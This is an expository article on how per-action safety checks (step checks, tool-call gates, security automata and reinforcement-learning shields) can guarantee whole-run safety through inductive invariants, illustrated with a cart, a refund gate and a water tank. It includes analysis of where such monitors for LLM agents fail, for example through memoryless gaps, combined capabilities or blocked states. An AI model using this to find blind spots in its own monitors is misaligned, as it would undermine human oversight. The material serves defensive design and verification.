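# When safety checks on single actions guarantee a safe sequence: the role of inductive invariants

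## How checks on single steps can protect a whole run

A step check is a rule that allows, blocks or replaces a proposed action before it takes effect. Robot controllers use such rules to stop motor commands that would lead to a collision. Software agents built on large language models act through tool calls (requests to read a file, run a command or send an email), and a monitor can apply a step check to each call before it runs. Checking one step at a time takes little computation, but the harm people want to prevent often comes from several steps together. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that emails contracts to a vendor and might pass on confidential files the vendor has no right to see. Reading a file and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other can leak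 a secret.

A rule about single steps protects the whole run under a specific condition, which comes from the theory of program correctness. Robert Floyd began this work in 1967 for traditional programs. Around 1975, a few computer scientists, including Leslie Lamport, extended it to programs in which many processes run at once, as Lamport (2025) recounts in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*. Control engineers use a closely related condition for machines, with one addition that step checks need.

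### States, actions and trajectories

The state of a system is everything the model records about the system and its surroundings that affects which futures are possible. For a cart on a straight track, position and speed are enough. An action is whatever the controller chooses at a given moment, such as braking. A transition is the single step from the present state to the next when an action is taken. The environment can also affect the result, for example through a gust of wind or another user deleting a file, so the same action from the same state can have several possible results. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run.

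The same terms apply to an agent's tool calls. In Solko-Breslin and colleagues' model, the state holds the facts about the environment that bear on the security policy, and a transition function gives the state that any proposed call would produce. The monitor suspends the call, computes that next state, and then either allows the call or blocks it, leaving the state unchanged.

The rules a step check can enforce depend on what the state includes. In a small example from Lamport, a variable x must equal 1 at some point before it may equal 2. The current value of x alone is not enough to tell whether a change to 2 would break the rule. Adding a second variable that becomes true once x has equalled 1 turns the rule into a test on the current state. A monitor could enforce "no outside email after reading the confidential file" in the same way, by setting a flag when the agent opens the file.

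*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a safety property as a requirement for which every infinite run that violates it has a finite opening stretch containing a "bad thing" that no continuation can repair. "The cart never hits the wall" is a safety property, because the crash happens at an identifiable step. "The cart eventually reaches the platform" is not, since a cart that has not arrived after a thousand steps may still do so. It is a liveness property, meaning that any finite run can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. The paper proves that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The guarantee discussed here covers only the safety part, because vetoing actions can keep a run from going wrong but cannot ensure that the cart reaches the platform.

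### Invariants and inductive invariants

A state is reachable if some run from a starting state leads to it. An invariant is a property that is true in every reachable state. Showing that a system never does harm therefore means showing that "this state is not harmful" is an invariant.

Checking every run separately is impractical for all but tiny systems. A controller with three possible actions at every step has about 3.5 billion different action sequences of length 20, and runs can be longer than that. An inductive invariant avoids this problem. It is a property that is true at the start and that every permitted step preserves, so if it is true before a step, it is also true afterward. One can verify it by examining single steps instead of whole runs.

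Every inductive invariant is an invariant, but some invariants are not inductive. Verification lectures at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, give the example of a counter that starts at 0 and holds a number from 0 to 6. A plus signal raises the number by 2 and a minus signal lowers it by 2, but the number stays the same if the move would take it out of range. The counter never shows 3, so "the number is not 3" is an invariant. It is not inductive, because it allows the number 1, and a plus signal takes 1 to 3. The counter never reaches 1, but someone who checks a single step knowing only that the number is not 3 cannot rule out 1. The property "the number is 0, 2, 4 or 6" is inductive because it holds at the start and every signal preserves it, and it also rules out 3.

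The inductive invariant that rules out a harm often looks unrelated to it. In *Transition Systems*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, a robot on a grid starts at (0, 5) and at each step moves one square north or one square southeast. A danger zone of radius 3 surrounds the origin. The robot never enters it, yet "outside the zone" is not inductive, because a step north from (0, −4), which is outside, would take the robot into the zone at its edge, (0, −3). The inductive invariant is x + y ≥ 5. A southeast step leaves x + y unchanged, and a north step raises it by one. Every point that satisfies the inequality is outside the zone, because its squared distance from the origin is at least 12.5, while the zone's edge is at a squared distance of 9.

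Every safe system has such a property, because the set of all reachable states is an inductive invariant, as Howell and Kapritsos (2024) point out in *Inductive Invariants*. That set is usually too complicated to write down, so one has to find a simpler inductive invariant. Lamport regards this as a skill that comes only with practice. He also holds that the only way to prove that something is an invariant is to show that it is inductive or that an inductive invariant implies it.

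### The conditions and the proof

Write I for the set of states that have the chosen property. A step check permits some actions in each state and refuses the rest. Three conditions make the trajectory safe:

- Start: every state in which a run can begin is in I.
- Preservation: from any state in I, every permitted action leads to a state in I, whatever the environment does.
- Exclusion: no state in I is harmful.

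The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be the states of any trajectory in which the check permitted every action. The start condition puts s₀ in I. If sₙ is in I, then sₙ₊₁ is too, by preservation, because the check permitted the action between them. So every state is in I, and by exclusion none is harmful. *ToolGate* (2026), a system that attaches a statement of requirements and effects to each tool a language model can call, bases its safety claim on the same induction over tool calls.

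The proof does not depend on how the controller picks its actions, so the check guarantees safety whether the controller is good, clumsy or hostile. This is much of its appeal for AI systems that nobody can analyse from the inside. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, defines safety filters as components that verify or modify a proposed action independently of the policy that proposed it. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, use this independence to replace one language model with another without a new safety calculation. Their certificate bounds a probability of harm, so it is weaker than the absolute guarantee above, but it is also independent of the controller.

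### A permitted action must always exist

A proof about an existing program covers the steps that program can take, but a filter removes steps and can remove too many. If the check refuses every action in some state, preservation holds there trivially, because there is no permitted action that could lead out of I. Similarly, a check that refuses every action in every state passes all three conditions.

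This problem is well known in program verification. "A program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties," Lamport writes, and in one of his examples two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. Each process raises a flag, then waits until the other's flag is down before using the resource. The two never use it together, so the safety property holds, but if both raise their flags before either has looked, both wait forever. A program stuck in this way is merely useless, but a vehicle keeps moving when its filter has no actions left to approve, and the proof no longer covers where it goes.

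A step check therefore needs a further condition:

- Existence: from every state in I, the check permits at least one action.

Control theory builds this requirement into its central definition, that of a controlled invariant set. From each state in such a set, some available action keeps the system in the set, whatever the environment does. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives the version for discrete steps, in which every state in the set has an input whose next state is also in the set. If the set contains the starting states and excludes the harmful ones, a step check can permit exactly those actions that are certain to keep the system in the set. Every permitted action then preserves the invariant by construction, and a permitted action always exists because the set is controlled invariant.

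*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses another method to ensure that a robot has a permitted action in every state the guarantee covers. It relies on a backup policy, a fixed rule for steering the robot back to a small region already proved safe. The constraints allow only actions that keep this way back open. The backup policy's own action satisfies them in every covered state, so at least one action is always permitted there.

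Baheri and Wei assume conditions under which a safe action always exists for software agents. Their model includes an action called HALT, which hands control to a human and ends the episode safely, and which is available in every state where harm has not already happened. They also assume that a blocked tool call changes nothing in the environment. Under these assumptions, even a filter that permits only HALT qualifies, though they call it "safe and useless". Whether stopping is safe at every moment depends on the task, and for a moving cart it is not.

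### A cart and a wall

A cart moves along a track towards a wall just past position 10. Its state is a pair (p, v), where p is its position and v is its speed, a whole number from 0 to 4. At each step, the controller changes v by −1, 0 or +1, keeping it within that range, and then the cart moves forward by the new v. The cart starts at rest at position 0. A state is harmful if p is greater than 10.

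The obvious step check permits an action if the next position is at most 10. Suppose that the controller accelerates whenever it can.

| Step | State (p, v) | Is p at most 10? | p + v(v−1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | yes | 1 |
| 2 | (3, 2) | yes | 4 |
| 3 | (6, 3) | yes | 9 |
| 4 | (10, 4) | yes | 16 |

The check approves all four steps, which bring the cart to (10, 4), at the limit and at full speed. Braking would cut its speed to 3 and move it to 13, and holding its speed would move it to 14. The check correctly rejects both moves, but by then the cart can't avoid passing the limit.

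The check fails only the existence condition. Let I be the set of states with p at most 10. Start holds because the cart starts in I. Preservation holds because the check permits only actions that lead to a state in I. Exclusion holds because no state in I is harmful. Existence fails at (10, 4), and at any other state where even braking carries the cart past the limit, because the check permits no action there. A reviewer who knew only the three conditions for programs would have approved this check.

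A better check takes account of the distance that the cart needs to stop. If it brakes from speed v, it moves forward by v−1, then by v−2, and so on down to 0. These distances add up to v(v−1)/2. So the quantity

D = p + v(v−1)/2

is the position at which the cart would come to rest if it braked from now on. The new check permits an action if the next state has D at most 10, and I is now the set of states with D at most 10.

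Start holds because D = 0 at (0, 0). Preservation holds by construction, as before. Exclusion holds because v(v−1)/2 is never negative when v is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so p is at most D, which is at most 10.

Existence is where the algebra is needed. Suppose that the cart is in I with v at least 1, and let it brake. The new speed is v−1 and the new position is p + v − 1, so the new value of D is

(p + v − 1) + (v−1)(v−2)/2 = p + (v−1)(2 + v − 2)/2 = p + v(v−1)/2.

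This equals the old value of D, so if D was at most 10 before braking, it still is afterwards, and the check permits braking. If v is 0, the cart can stay where it is, which also leaves D unchanged. So every state in I has a permitted action, and by the induction above, the cart never hits the wall on a run of any length, under any controller.

Of the other two actions, holding the speed raises D by v, and accelerating raises it by 2v + 1. In the run above, the check permits the first three accelerations, which bring D to 9, and rejects the fourth, which would bring it to 16. It also rejects holding the speed at (6, 3), since D would rise to 12. The cart can therefore only brake, which takes it to (8, 2). It must brake again, which takes it to (9, 1). The controller can then stop the cart there, or let it roll on to (10, 1) and stop it at the limit.

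The formula is also as permissive as any safe check could be. No action lowers D, so once D exceeds 10, it stays above 10. Until the cart crashes, p is at most 10, so v(v−1)/2 must be at least 1 and v must be at least 2. The cart therefore advances at least two positions at every step and must hit the wall. Of the 55 states with a position from 0 to 10, ten make a crash unavoidable: one at speed 2, three at speed 3 and six at speed 4.

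Roboticists have a name for such states. *Inevitable collision states* introduced the term for states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the system does next, and LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, illustrates it with a vehicle that is two metres from a wall at 100 kilometres an hour. In continuous time, with unit mass and a braking force of at most 1, the stopping distance is v²/2. The cart's v(v−1)/2 is slightly shorter because the cart changes its speed first and moves afterwards. (Keeping a continuously moving system inside its safe set takes a different tool, the control barrier function.)

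A step check does not have to use the largest possible set. "Position at most 10 and speed at most 1" also satisfies all four conditions and is easier to verify, but under that rule the cart needs ten steps to reach position 10, compared with six under the rule based on D. A smaller invariant is often simpler to find and prove, but the system performs less well. For the cart, a few lines of algebra gave the largest set. When there is no obvious formula but the model is finite, an algorithm can compute that set.

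## How to test whether a given step check is enough

The cart's check came with a formula that proved it. Someone who has to judge an existing check usually gets only its code or configuration, with no stated invariant. The four conditions still apply, and they give a procedure:

1. List what the check reads about the proposed action and the current state, and what it remembers from earlier steps.
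2. Write down the property I that it is meant to keep true. Confirm that I holds at the start and excludes the harm.
3. Look for a state in I and an approved action that can lead out of I.
4. Look for a state in I where the check approves no action.

If neither search can succeed, the check keeps runs of any length safe. Proving that neither can succeed requires covering every state in I, by algebra, with a solver or by complete enumeration, so a few thousand test runs without a failure are not enough.

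The list in step 1 is often long. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate for agents that change orders or issue refunds, and notes that the right verdict may depend on backend records, earlier actions, what the user has seen, a prior authorisation, or whether the agent has already tried the same operation. Identifying the actions takes the same care. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) points out that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

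### Reading a counterexample

Suppose a customer has paid 100 euros and an agent may refund the money in any number of payments. Let r be the total refunded so far. To prevent excess refunds, r ≤ 100 must always hold. Assume for now that every refund passes through the gate and that every approved refund goes out in full. The table shows three possible gates, where a is the proposed refund and m is the total of approved refunds stored by the gate.

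| Gate | Approves a when | Counterexample | Can a run reach it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per refund | a ≤ 100 | r = 60, a = 60 | yes | extend the state: remember the total |
| Late test | m ≤ 100 | r = m = 60, a = 60 | yes | tighten the check: test m + a |
| Running total | m + a ≤ 100 | r = 90, m = 0, a = 50 | no | strengthen the property: add r = m |

In each case, an approved refund takes r above 100. The right response depends on whether any run reaches the state where the counterexample starts. A single refund of 60 euros brings r to 60, so the cap per refund and the late test can both fail in an actual run. The late test already has the information it needs, so the repair is to compare the right quantity with 100. The cap per refund needs more information. Lowering it doesn't help, because the agent could still issue 101 refunds of one euro each.

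The running total is a sound check, despite the counterexample in step 3. Both r and m start at 0 and rise together, so no run reaches r = 90 with m = 0. The property r ≤ 100 is too weak for the induction because it allows states in which the gate's recorded total m differs from r. The stronger property "r = m and m ≤ 100" is inductive because an approved refund raises both totals by a and leaves them at most 100.

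The counterexample also shows that the proof relies on r = m. If staff can issue refunds by hand, a run can reach r = 90 with m = 0, and the gate fails. The gate then has to read r from the shop's records, and staff refunds have to obey the same limit, because a gate on the agent alone cannot stop staff from exceeding it. If some approved payments fail to go out, r falls below m. Replacing r = m with r ≤ m restores the proof, and the only drawback is that the gate is stricter than necessary.

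Once the total reaches 100, the gate refuses every further refund. Step 4 is to check what the agent can still do. Here it can reply to the customer or hand over to a person, so an approved action remains. Some published proofs omit this check. In the induction in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), every step ends in either a secure transition or "an algebraic deadlock", in which the gate has blocked the call and the environment stays as it was. This proves that the gate itself never leads the system into a bad state. Whether the deadlock is acceptable depends on whether the environment really stays as it was.

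### What a check without memory can enforce

A check whose only input is the proposed action must give the same verdict on that action every time, so it amounts to a fixed set A of approved actions. It allows a run if and only if every action in the run belongs to A. Conversely, any set A defines such a check, which approves only the members of A. Memoryless checks can therefore enforce exactly the rules of the form "every action belongs to A".

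The rule "no outside email after reading the confidential file" does not have this form. Some permitted runs include reading the file and others include sending an outside email, so A would have to contain both actions. The check would then also approve reading the file and then sending the email. A check without memory can prevent this leak only by banning one of the two actions outright.

A check that reads the current state of the world can do more, even if it stores nothing. For example, the cart's check needs only the current position and speed.

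*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a personal assistant agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. Even the tightest list of allowed tools must include one that lists transactions and one that sends money, so it lets the agent send any amount to anyone. Limits on the arguments cannot be set in advance either, because the agent learns the right recipient and amount only when it reads the transactions. Sapien stores the results of earlier calls, so its policy can require the agent to list the transactions first and then use only a sender and an amount from that list when it sends money. The paper tests these policies against an attacker who controls every call the agent proposes. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, the policies ruled out 62–85% of attacks, about twice as many as lists of allowed tools did.

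Many useful rules can be checked without a record of earlier actions. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) note in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a monitor that sees every action and can stop each one can exactly enforce any ban on a named set of harmful actions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examined the security and safety requirements in three agent benchmarks and found that ordinary program code could enforce 74% of them, mostly by validating inputs or asking the user to confirm. Only five requirements needed rules about the order of events or the flow of information, and these were simple, such as blocking all other tools until the user has logged in. However, these counts cover only requirements that someone had already written down, and harmful combinations of actions are easy to leave out.

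Approving the parts of a system one at a time has the same weakness as approving actions one at a time. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden capability f. An agent with only u₁ cannot obtain f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, but the two agents together can. The property "nobody has f" is therefore not inductive, because it holds when the agents have u₁ and u₂ but can obtain f in the next step. The check should instead preserve the property "the agents do not have both u₁ and u₂", which requires a record of the capabilities it has already granted.

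Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied privilege escalation through combined capabilities for decades, and adds a measurement of how often tools depend on each other in this way. In 42.6% of 900 tool-use runs from two public benchmarks, at least one step needed several capabilities at once. Most such dependencies may be harmless (comparing trip prices, for example, requires both a flight search and a hotel search), so we can infer little from this figure about how often separate approval leads to harm.

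### Security automata

Schneider gave the standard account of monitors with memory. These monitors watch a program's steps and terminate it when the next step would break a policy. He described their memory with a security automaton, which has a set of states, one or more starting states, and transitions that give the next state for each action observed. If the current state has no transition for the next action, the monitor stops the program.

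His example is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". In "no file read", every action has a transition, and reading a file leads to "file read". In "file read", every action except sending has a transition. A flag like the one for the confidential file is enough to store the state.

Adding the automaton's state to the state of the system turns a rule about histories into an inductive invariant. Let s be the state of the system and q the state of the automaton, and treat the pair (s, q) as the state. Give the automaton one more state, "violated", and send every missing transition there. The step check approves an action unless it would take q to "violated". Let I be the set of pairs in which q is not "violated":

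- Start holds because the automaton does not begin in "violated".
- Preservation holds because the check refuses every action that would lead there.
- Exclusion holds because q is "violated" exactly when the history has broken the rule.

The same construction works for any rule that a security automaton can express. Lamport's added variable, which records whether x has ever equalled 1, is a simple example.

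The construction does not guarantee existence. For the rule "the cart's position never exceeds 10", the automaton needs only one state besides "violated", and the resulting check is the naive one that lets the cart reach (10, 4). The automaton does not represent braking distances, so step 4 has to examine the pair (s, q), where s includes the speed.

Schneider shows that monitors of this kind enforce only safety properties. A monitor has no information about future steps, and the program might end at any point, so the monitor must reject a run as soon as the run breaks the policy, even if later steps would have repaired it. It must also reject every bad run after finitely many steps.

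The converse is false, because some safety properties cannot be enforced by any monitor. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. A violation happens at an identifiable moment, but a monitor cannot prevent it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the program.

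Monitors running side by side enforce all their policies at once, so a designer can write a complex policy as a set of simple ones. But the combined checks can fail the existence condition even when each check meets it. Suppose one check lets a support agent reply only after it has closed the ticket, and another lets it close the ticket only after it has replied. Each check on its own leaves the agent something to do, but together they permanently block both actions.

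### How much the check has to remember

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it stores less than the full history. His main case is a monitor that stores only the set of past actions, without their order or number. Such a monitor can forbid sending after reading. It can also enforce the Chinese Wall policy, which bars a consultant who has seen one company's data from seeing a competitor's, and a scheme that treats a program as a browser once it has opened a network connection and then denies it access to the user's files.

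Fong proves that a monitor that remembers which actions have occurred, but not their order, is weaker than a general security automaton. For example, a rule might permit only the sequences abcd and badc, along with their opening parts. The monitor must then allow c after ab and d after ba. Since its memory is the same set {a, b} in both cases, it has to allow both c and d in each, so it also lets through abdc and bacd, which the rule forbids.

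The argument works for any kind of memory, and it gives a quick test to run before looking for an invariant. The test is to look for two permitted histories that leave the memory in the same state, and an action that the rule allows after only one of them. If these exist, no check with that memory can enforce the rule exactly. Otherwise, the memory is sufficient, provided that the check can update it from its old contents and the new action. For the refund gate, a set of past actions fails this test, because one refund of 40 euros and two refunds of 40 euros leave the same set, but another refund of 40 euros is acceptable only if there has been just one so far.

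Fong arranges the kinds of memory in a lattice, with the full history at the top and memoryless checks at the bottom. The ordering depends on how the system describes its actions. If every log entry includes its position in the sequence, the set of past entries determines their order, so a monitor that stores only this set can enforce every policy that a monitor with the full history can. Step 1 should therefore include recording what each log entry contains.

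### Which rules a gate can enforce

Schneider's monitors terminate the program, whereas a gate on tool calls normally refuses one call and lets the agent continue. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, characterises what such a gate can do when the effects of a call cannot be undone. The gate receives the history of executed actions, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. The theorem assumes these answers are correct, and Ray covers judges that make mistakes in separate, statistical results. To enforce a policy, the gate must be sound, so that whatever the agent proposes, the actions it lets through satisfy the policy. It must also be transparent, so that it changes nothing when the agent's proposals already comply, which rules out gates that stay safe by refusing everything.

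Ray's Theorem 1 covers gates that run on an automaton with finitely many control states, registers for data such as names, and counters, including one for each recipient if needed. If a policy permits at least one run, such a gate can enforce it if and only if the policy is a safety property and an automaton of the same kind can recognise the histories that have not yet broken it.

One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the recogniser alongside the agent and blocks each action the recogniser would reject. A blocked action has no effect, so the executed history stays good, and an agent that complies is never blocked.

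For the other direction, suppose that the policy is not a safety property. Then some infinite run x violates it, although every finite prefix of x can be extended to a compliant run. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of x in order. At each step, the history and the proposed action also begin some compliant run, and transparency forces the gate to allow the action in that run. The gate's decision depends only on the history and the proposed action, so it allows the action in x as well. By induction, the gate allows all of x, so it is not sound. The gate also provides the required recogniser, which runs the gate on a history and rejects at the first action the gate does not allow.

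Ray's example of a rule that no gate can enforce is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A gate has to allow the payment, because the compliant run "pay, confirm" begins with it. If the agent then looks up account balances forever, the rule is broken, but at no step does the missing confirmation become final. (The proof needs soundness to mean that an infinite run of executed actions satisfies the policy. Ray's formal definition asks only that no finite part of the run is beyond repair, and under that weaker reading a gate that allows everything would count as enforcing this rule.)

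More powerful monitors can enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, study monitors that can suppress an action without ending the program and insert actions later. Such a monitor can hold back a payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both, but this works only if the payment can wait. Alternatively, the rule can be changed to "No new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed." This is a safety property, an ordinary gate can enforce it, and it limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment.

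The theorem relies on neutral refusal, the assumption that blocking an action changes nothing and is always safe. In Ray's model, a block is an action with no external effect, so every state meets the existence condition. The theorem does not cover delays, retries, changes in what the agent proposes next, or systems like the cart.

Ray also notes that if the gate can be any computable one, not just one of these automata, it can enforce any safety property for which a program can decide whether a history is still good. Amer and colleagues find the same limit for monitors that stop a program, showing that an error-free monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden.

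None of these results cover secrecy in the strict sense, because it is not a property of single runs. For example, an agent might send a vendor the message "received". If the agent always sends this message, the vendor learns nothing about the confidential file, but if it sends the message only when the file names a competitor, the vendor learns that it does. The run can look the same in both cases. The difference is what the agent would have done with another file. Schneider explains that monitors meant to stop information flow enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy, such as no sending after reading, so they also block some harmless messages.

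### When an algorithm can do the testing

Once someone has written down a candidate for I, step 3 involves checking only single actions. Without a candidate, one has to determine whether any sequence of approved actions ever reaches a harmful state, and for some systems no general method can do this.

The classic result comes from access control. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, model a computer's permissions as a table, with a row for each user or process and a column for each thing it might access. Each cell lists rights such as "read" or "own". A command first tests whether certain rights are present, and if they are, it adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. For example, the owner of a file may give another process the right to read it. The "safety problem" is to determine whether some sequence of commands, each authorised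 by its own test, can put a given right into a cell that did not already contain it, which they call a leak. A leak is not always bad, since owners share files on purpose, so Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman suggest removing the trusted users from the table before looking for leaks.

"Protection in Operating Systems" proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a right can leak. The proof builds a permission table that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A chain of subjects, each owning the next, represents the machine's tape. Each subject's rights over itself encode the symbol in its cell of the tape and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's internal state. Each command carries out one move of the machine. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm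 can decide for every machine whether it will.

The problem is easier for restricted systems. If every command performs only one basic operation, an algorithm can solve it, though Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems are "not terribly realistic". Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected a faulty assumption in the analysis of how hard this case is. If commands cannot create anything new, the table has finitely many possible contents and the problem is decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it with a moderate amount of memory, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case.

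Harrison and colleagues stress that their result leaves room for proofs about particular systems, for which someone may still find a suitable invariant.

Ray finds a similar boundary in languages for writing agent rules. If a language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and compare with zero, its rules can simulate any computer program. No algorithm can then decide whether a given set of rules will ever block anything. The gate still works, because each verdict takes only one step of the automaton.

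The question becomes decidable, again within PSPACE, if counters only go up, each test compares one counter (plus the proposed amount, if any) with a fixed number, and the rules treat each recipient separately. The search is then finite because a counter's exact value stops mattering once it passes the largest number in any rule, and because if any recipient's limit can be broken, a run involving only that recipient can break it. This restricted language can express spending limits for each recipient, a requirement to log in before access, and a ban on sending after the user has withdrawn permission. It can also express the refund gate with a running total, since the gate's only counter rises and its only limit is 100. If cancelled refunds could lower the total, the gate would need a counter that goes down, and Ray's method would no longer cover it.

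## Computing the permitted actions from a finite model: shields

For the cart and the refund gate, a person had to find the invariant. If the model of the system has finitely many states, a program can find it instead. The program computes the largest controlled invariant set that contains no harmful states, and the step check then permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system in that set. A step check computed in advance like this is called a shield.

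*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the learner) tries actions, receives rewards and gradually works out a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Some errors are too serious to leave to trial and error, since the learner must crash before a penalty can teach it to avoid crashing. A shield blocks actions that would lead to such errors, starting from the first step of training.

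### From a rule and a model to a game

One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a controller that opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The learner's task is to save heating energy, and nobody has told it how energy use depends on the water level. The shield for the tank takes five steps to build and use:

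1. Write the safety rule as an automaton, like the security automata described earlier. Here the automaton counts the seconds since the valve last switched.
2. Write an abstraction of the environment, a simplified model that lists everything that could happen next. For the tank it tracks the water level and leaves out energy use, which has no bearing on safety.
3. Pair the states of the two automata and treat the result as a game. The controller chooses the valve setting, and the environment chooses any inflow and outflow the model allows. The environment wins if the run ever breaks the rule.
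4. Compute the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does.
5. At run time, permit an action only if every next state it could lead to is in the winning region.

The game for the tank has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93, because three seconds of inflow at the maximum rate add 6 litres, enough to fill the tank from a level of 94. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres.

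### Deleting states until nothing changes

The winning region is the largest controlled invariant set without harmful states. A short algorithm finds it by starting with all states that are not themselves harmful, then repeatedly deleting every state in which no action is certain to lead to a state still in the set. It stops when a round deletes nothing.

For the cart, the algorithm starts with 55 states, and the table shows the positions that each round deletes. No round deletes a state with speed 0 or 1.

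| Round | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 4 | States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9, 10 | 8, 9, 10 | 49 |
| 2 | none | 8 | 6, 7 | 46 |
| 3 | none | none | 5 | 45 |
| 4 | none | none | none | 45 |

Round 1 removes the states from which even braking takes the cart past 10 at the next step. Round 2 removes those from which braking leads to a state removed in round 1, and so on. The state (5, 4) is removed in round 3, because a braking cart moves from 5 to 8, then to 10, then to 11. The algorithm needs no formula for stopping distance, yet the 45 states left are exactly those with p + v(v−1)/2 at most 10.

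A faster version works backward from the harmful states and, according to the overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, takes time proportional to the size of the game. The algorithm can end with an empty set. If a gust of wind could push even a standing cart forward by one position at every step, the algorithm would eventually remove every state, and no shield could keep the cart safe.

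### Why the shield is safe and no stricter than necessary

Let W be the set that remains. The last round deleted nothing, so every state in W has an action certain to lead back into W. W is therefore a controlled invariant set without harmful states, and the shield meets all four conditions if the run starts in W. This is true for any learner, from the first random action of training.

W is also the largest set with these properties, because it contains every controlled invariant set C of harmless states. All of C is present at the beginning. While all of C is present, each of its states has an action that is certain to lead to a state in C, so the next round deletes none of these states. C therefore survives every round.

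The shield therefore blocks an action only when every check that permits it is unsafe in the model. Suppose the shield blocks action a in some state of W. Then a could lead to a state outside W, which is either harmful or was deleted in some round. From a state deleted in round 3, for example, every action could lead to harm or to a state deleted in round 1 or 2. Such outcomes can continue until the run reaches harm, whatever the controller does.

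A shield can forbid an action that is safe in the real system, because the shield is computed from the model. If the tank's real inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 would be harmless, but a shield built for 2 litres a second would still forbid it. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore state only that each action the shield blocks would have a non-zero chance of leading to a violation in some environment that fits the model and everything observed so far.

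### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A preemptive shield acts before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions. A post-posed shield acts after the learner chooses, and replaces the action with a permitted one if it isn't already permitted. Newer papers usually call these pre-shields and post-shields. Both keep the run in W, so the choice between them depends on how they affect learning.

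With a preemptive shield, the learner faces an ordinary learning problem with fewer actions and still makes the final choice. However, the learning algorithm has to accept a list of permitted actions that changes at every step. Several common algorithms have versions that do, but others are hard to adapt.

A post-posed shield works with any controller, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield. During training, however, when the shield replaces the learner's action, the reward that follows belongs to the replacement, so it is unclear how the learner should update. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalizing the blocked action or giving it the replacement's reward. With the second option, the learner may keep choosing unsafe actions indefinitely, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends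 crediting the reward to the action that was carried out. The learner can also submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first permitted one, so that it interferes less with the learner's choices.

Neither form of shield necessarily breaks a learning algorithm's convergence guarantee. As long as the shield follows a fixed rule, the shield and the environment together behave like another environment of the usual kind. The learner may also need to observe the shield's internal state, such as the number of seconds since the valve last switched.

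A shield used in training has to stay on afterward. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of removing it on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, with shields that limit the probability of a violation over a few steps. Shielded learners performed better during training in every case. But in most experiments, the policies they had learned were less safe without the shield than the policies of learners that had never had one, even when the shield gave negative rewards for blocked actions.

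### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of problem. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall. The smaller grid, 9 by 9 squares, also had bombs on which the robot could stay for at most two steps in a row. The larger grid, 15 by 9, had a second robot circling the centre. On a desktop computer, computing the shield took 2 seconds for the smaller grid and 0.6 seconds for the larger one. Only the unshielded learners received negative rewards. On the larger grid, the only learner to find the best route was one that ranked three actions and received no penalty when the shield blocked its choices.

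A simulated car learned to drive around a block with a shield whose only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. It never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The submarine's performance did not change. For the water tank, learners reached the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

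The lack of violations was expected, because the proof guarantees it whenever the simulator fits the model. That the shields did not make learning worse, and often made it faster, is more useful to know, though the problems were small and their models easy to write.

### Does a shield need a model?

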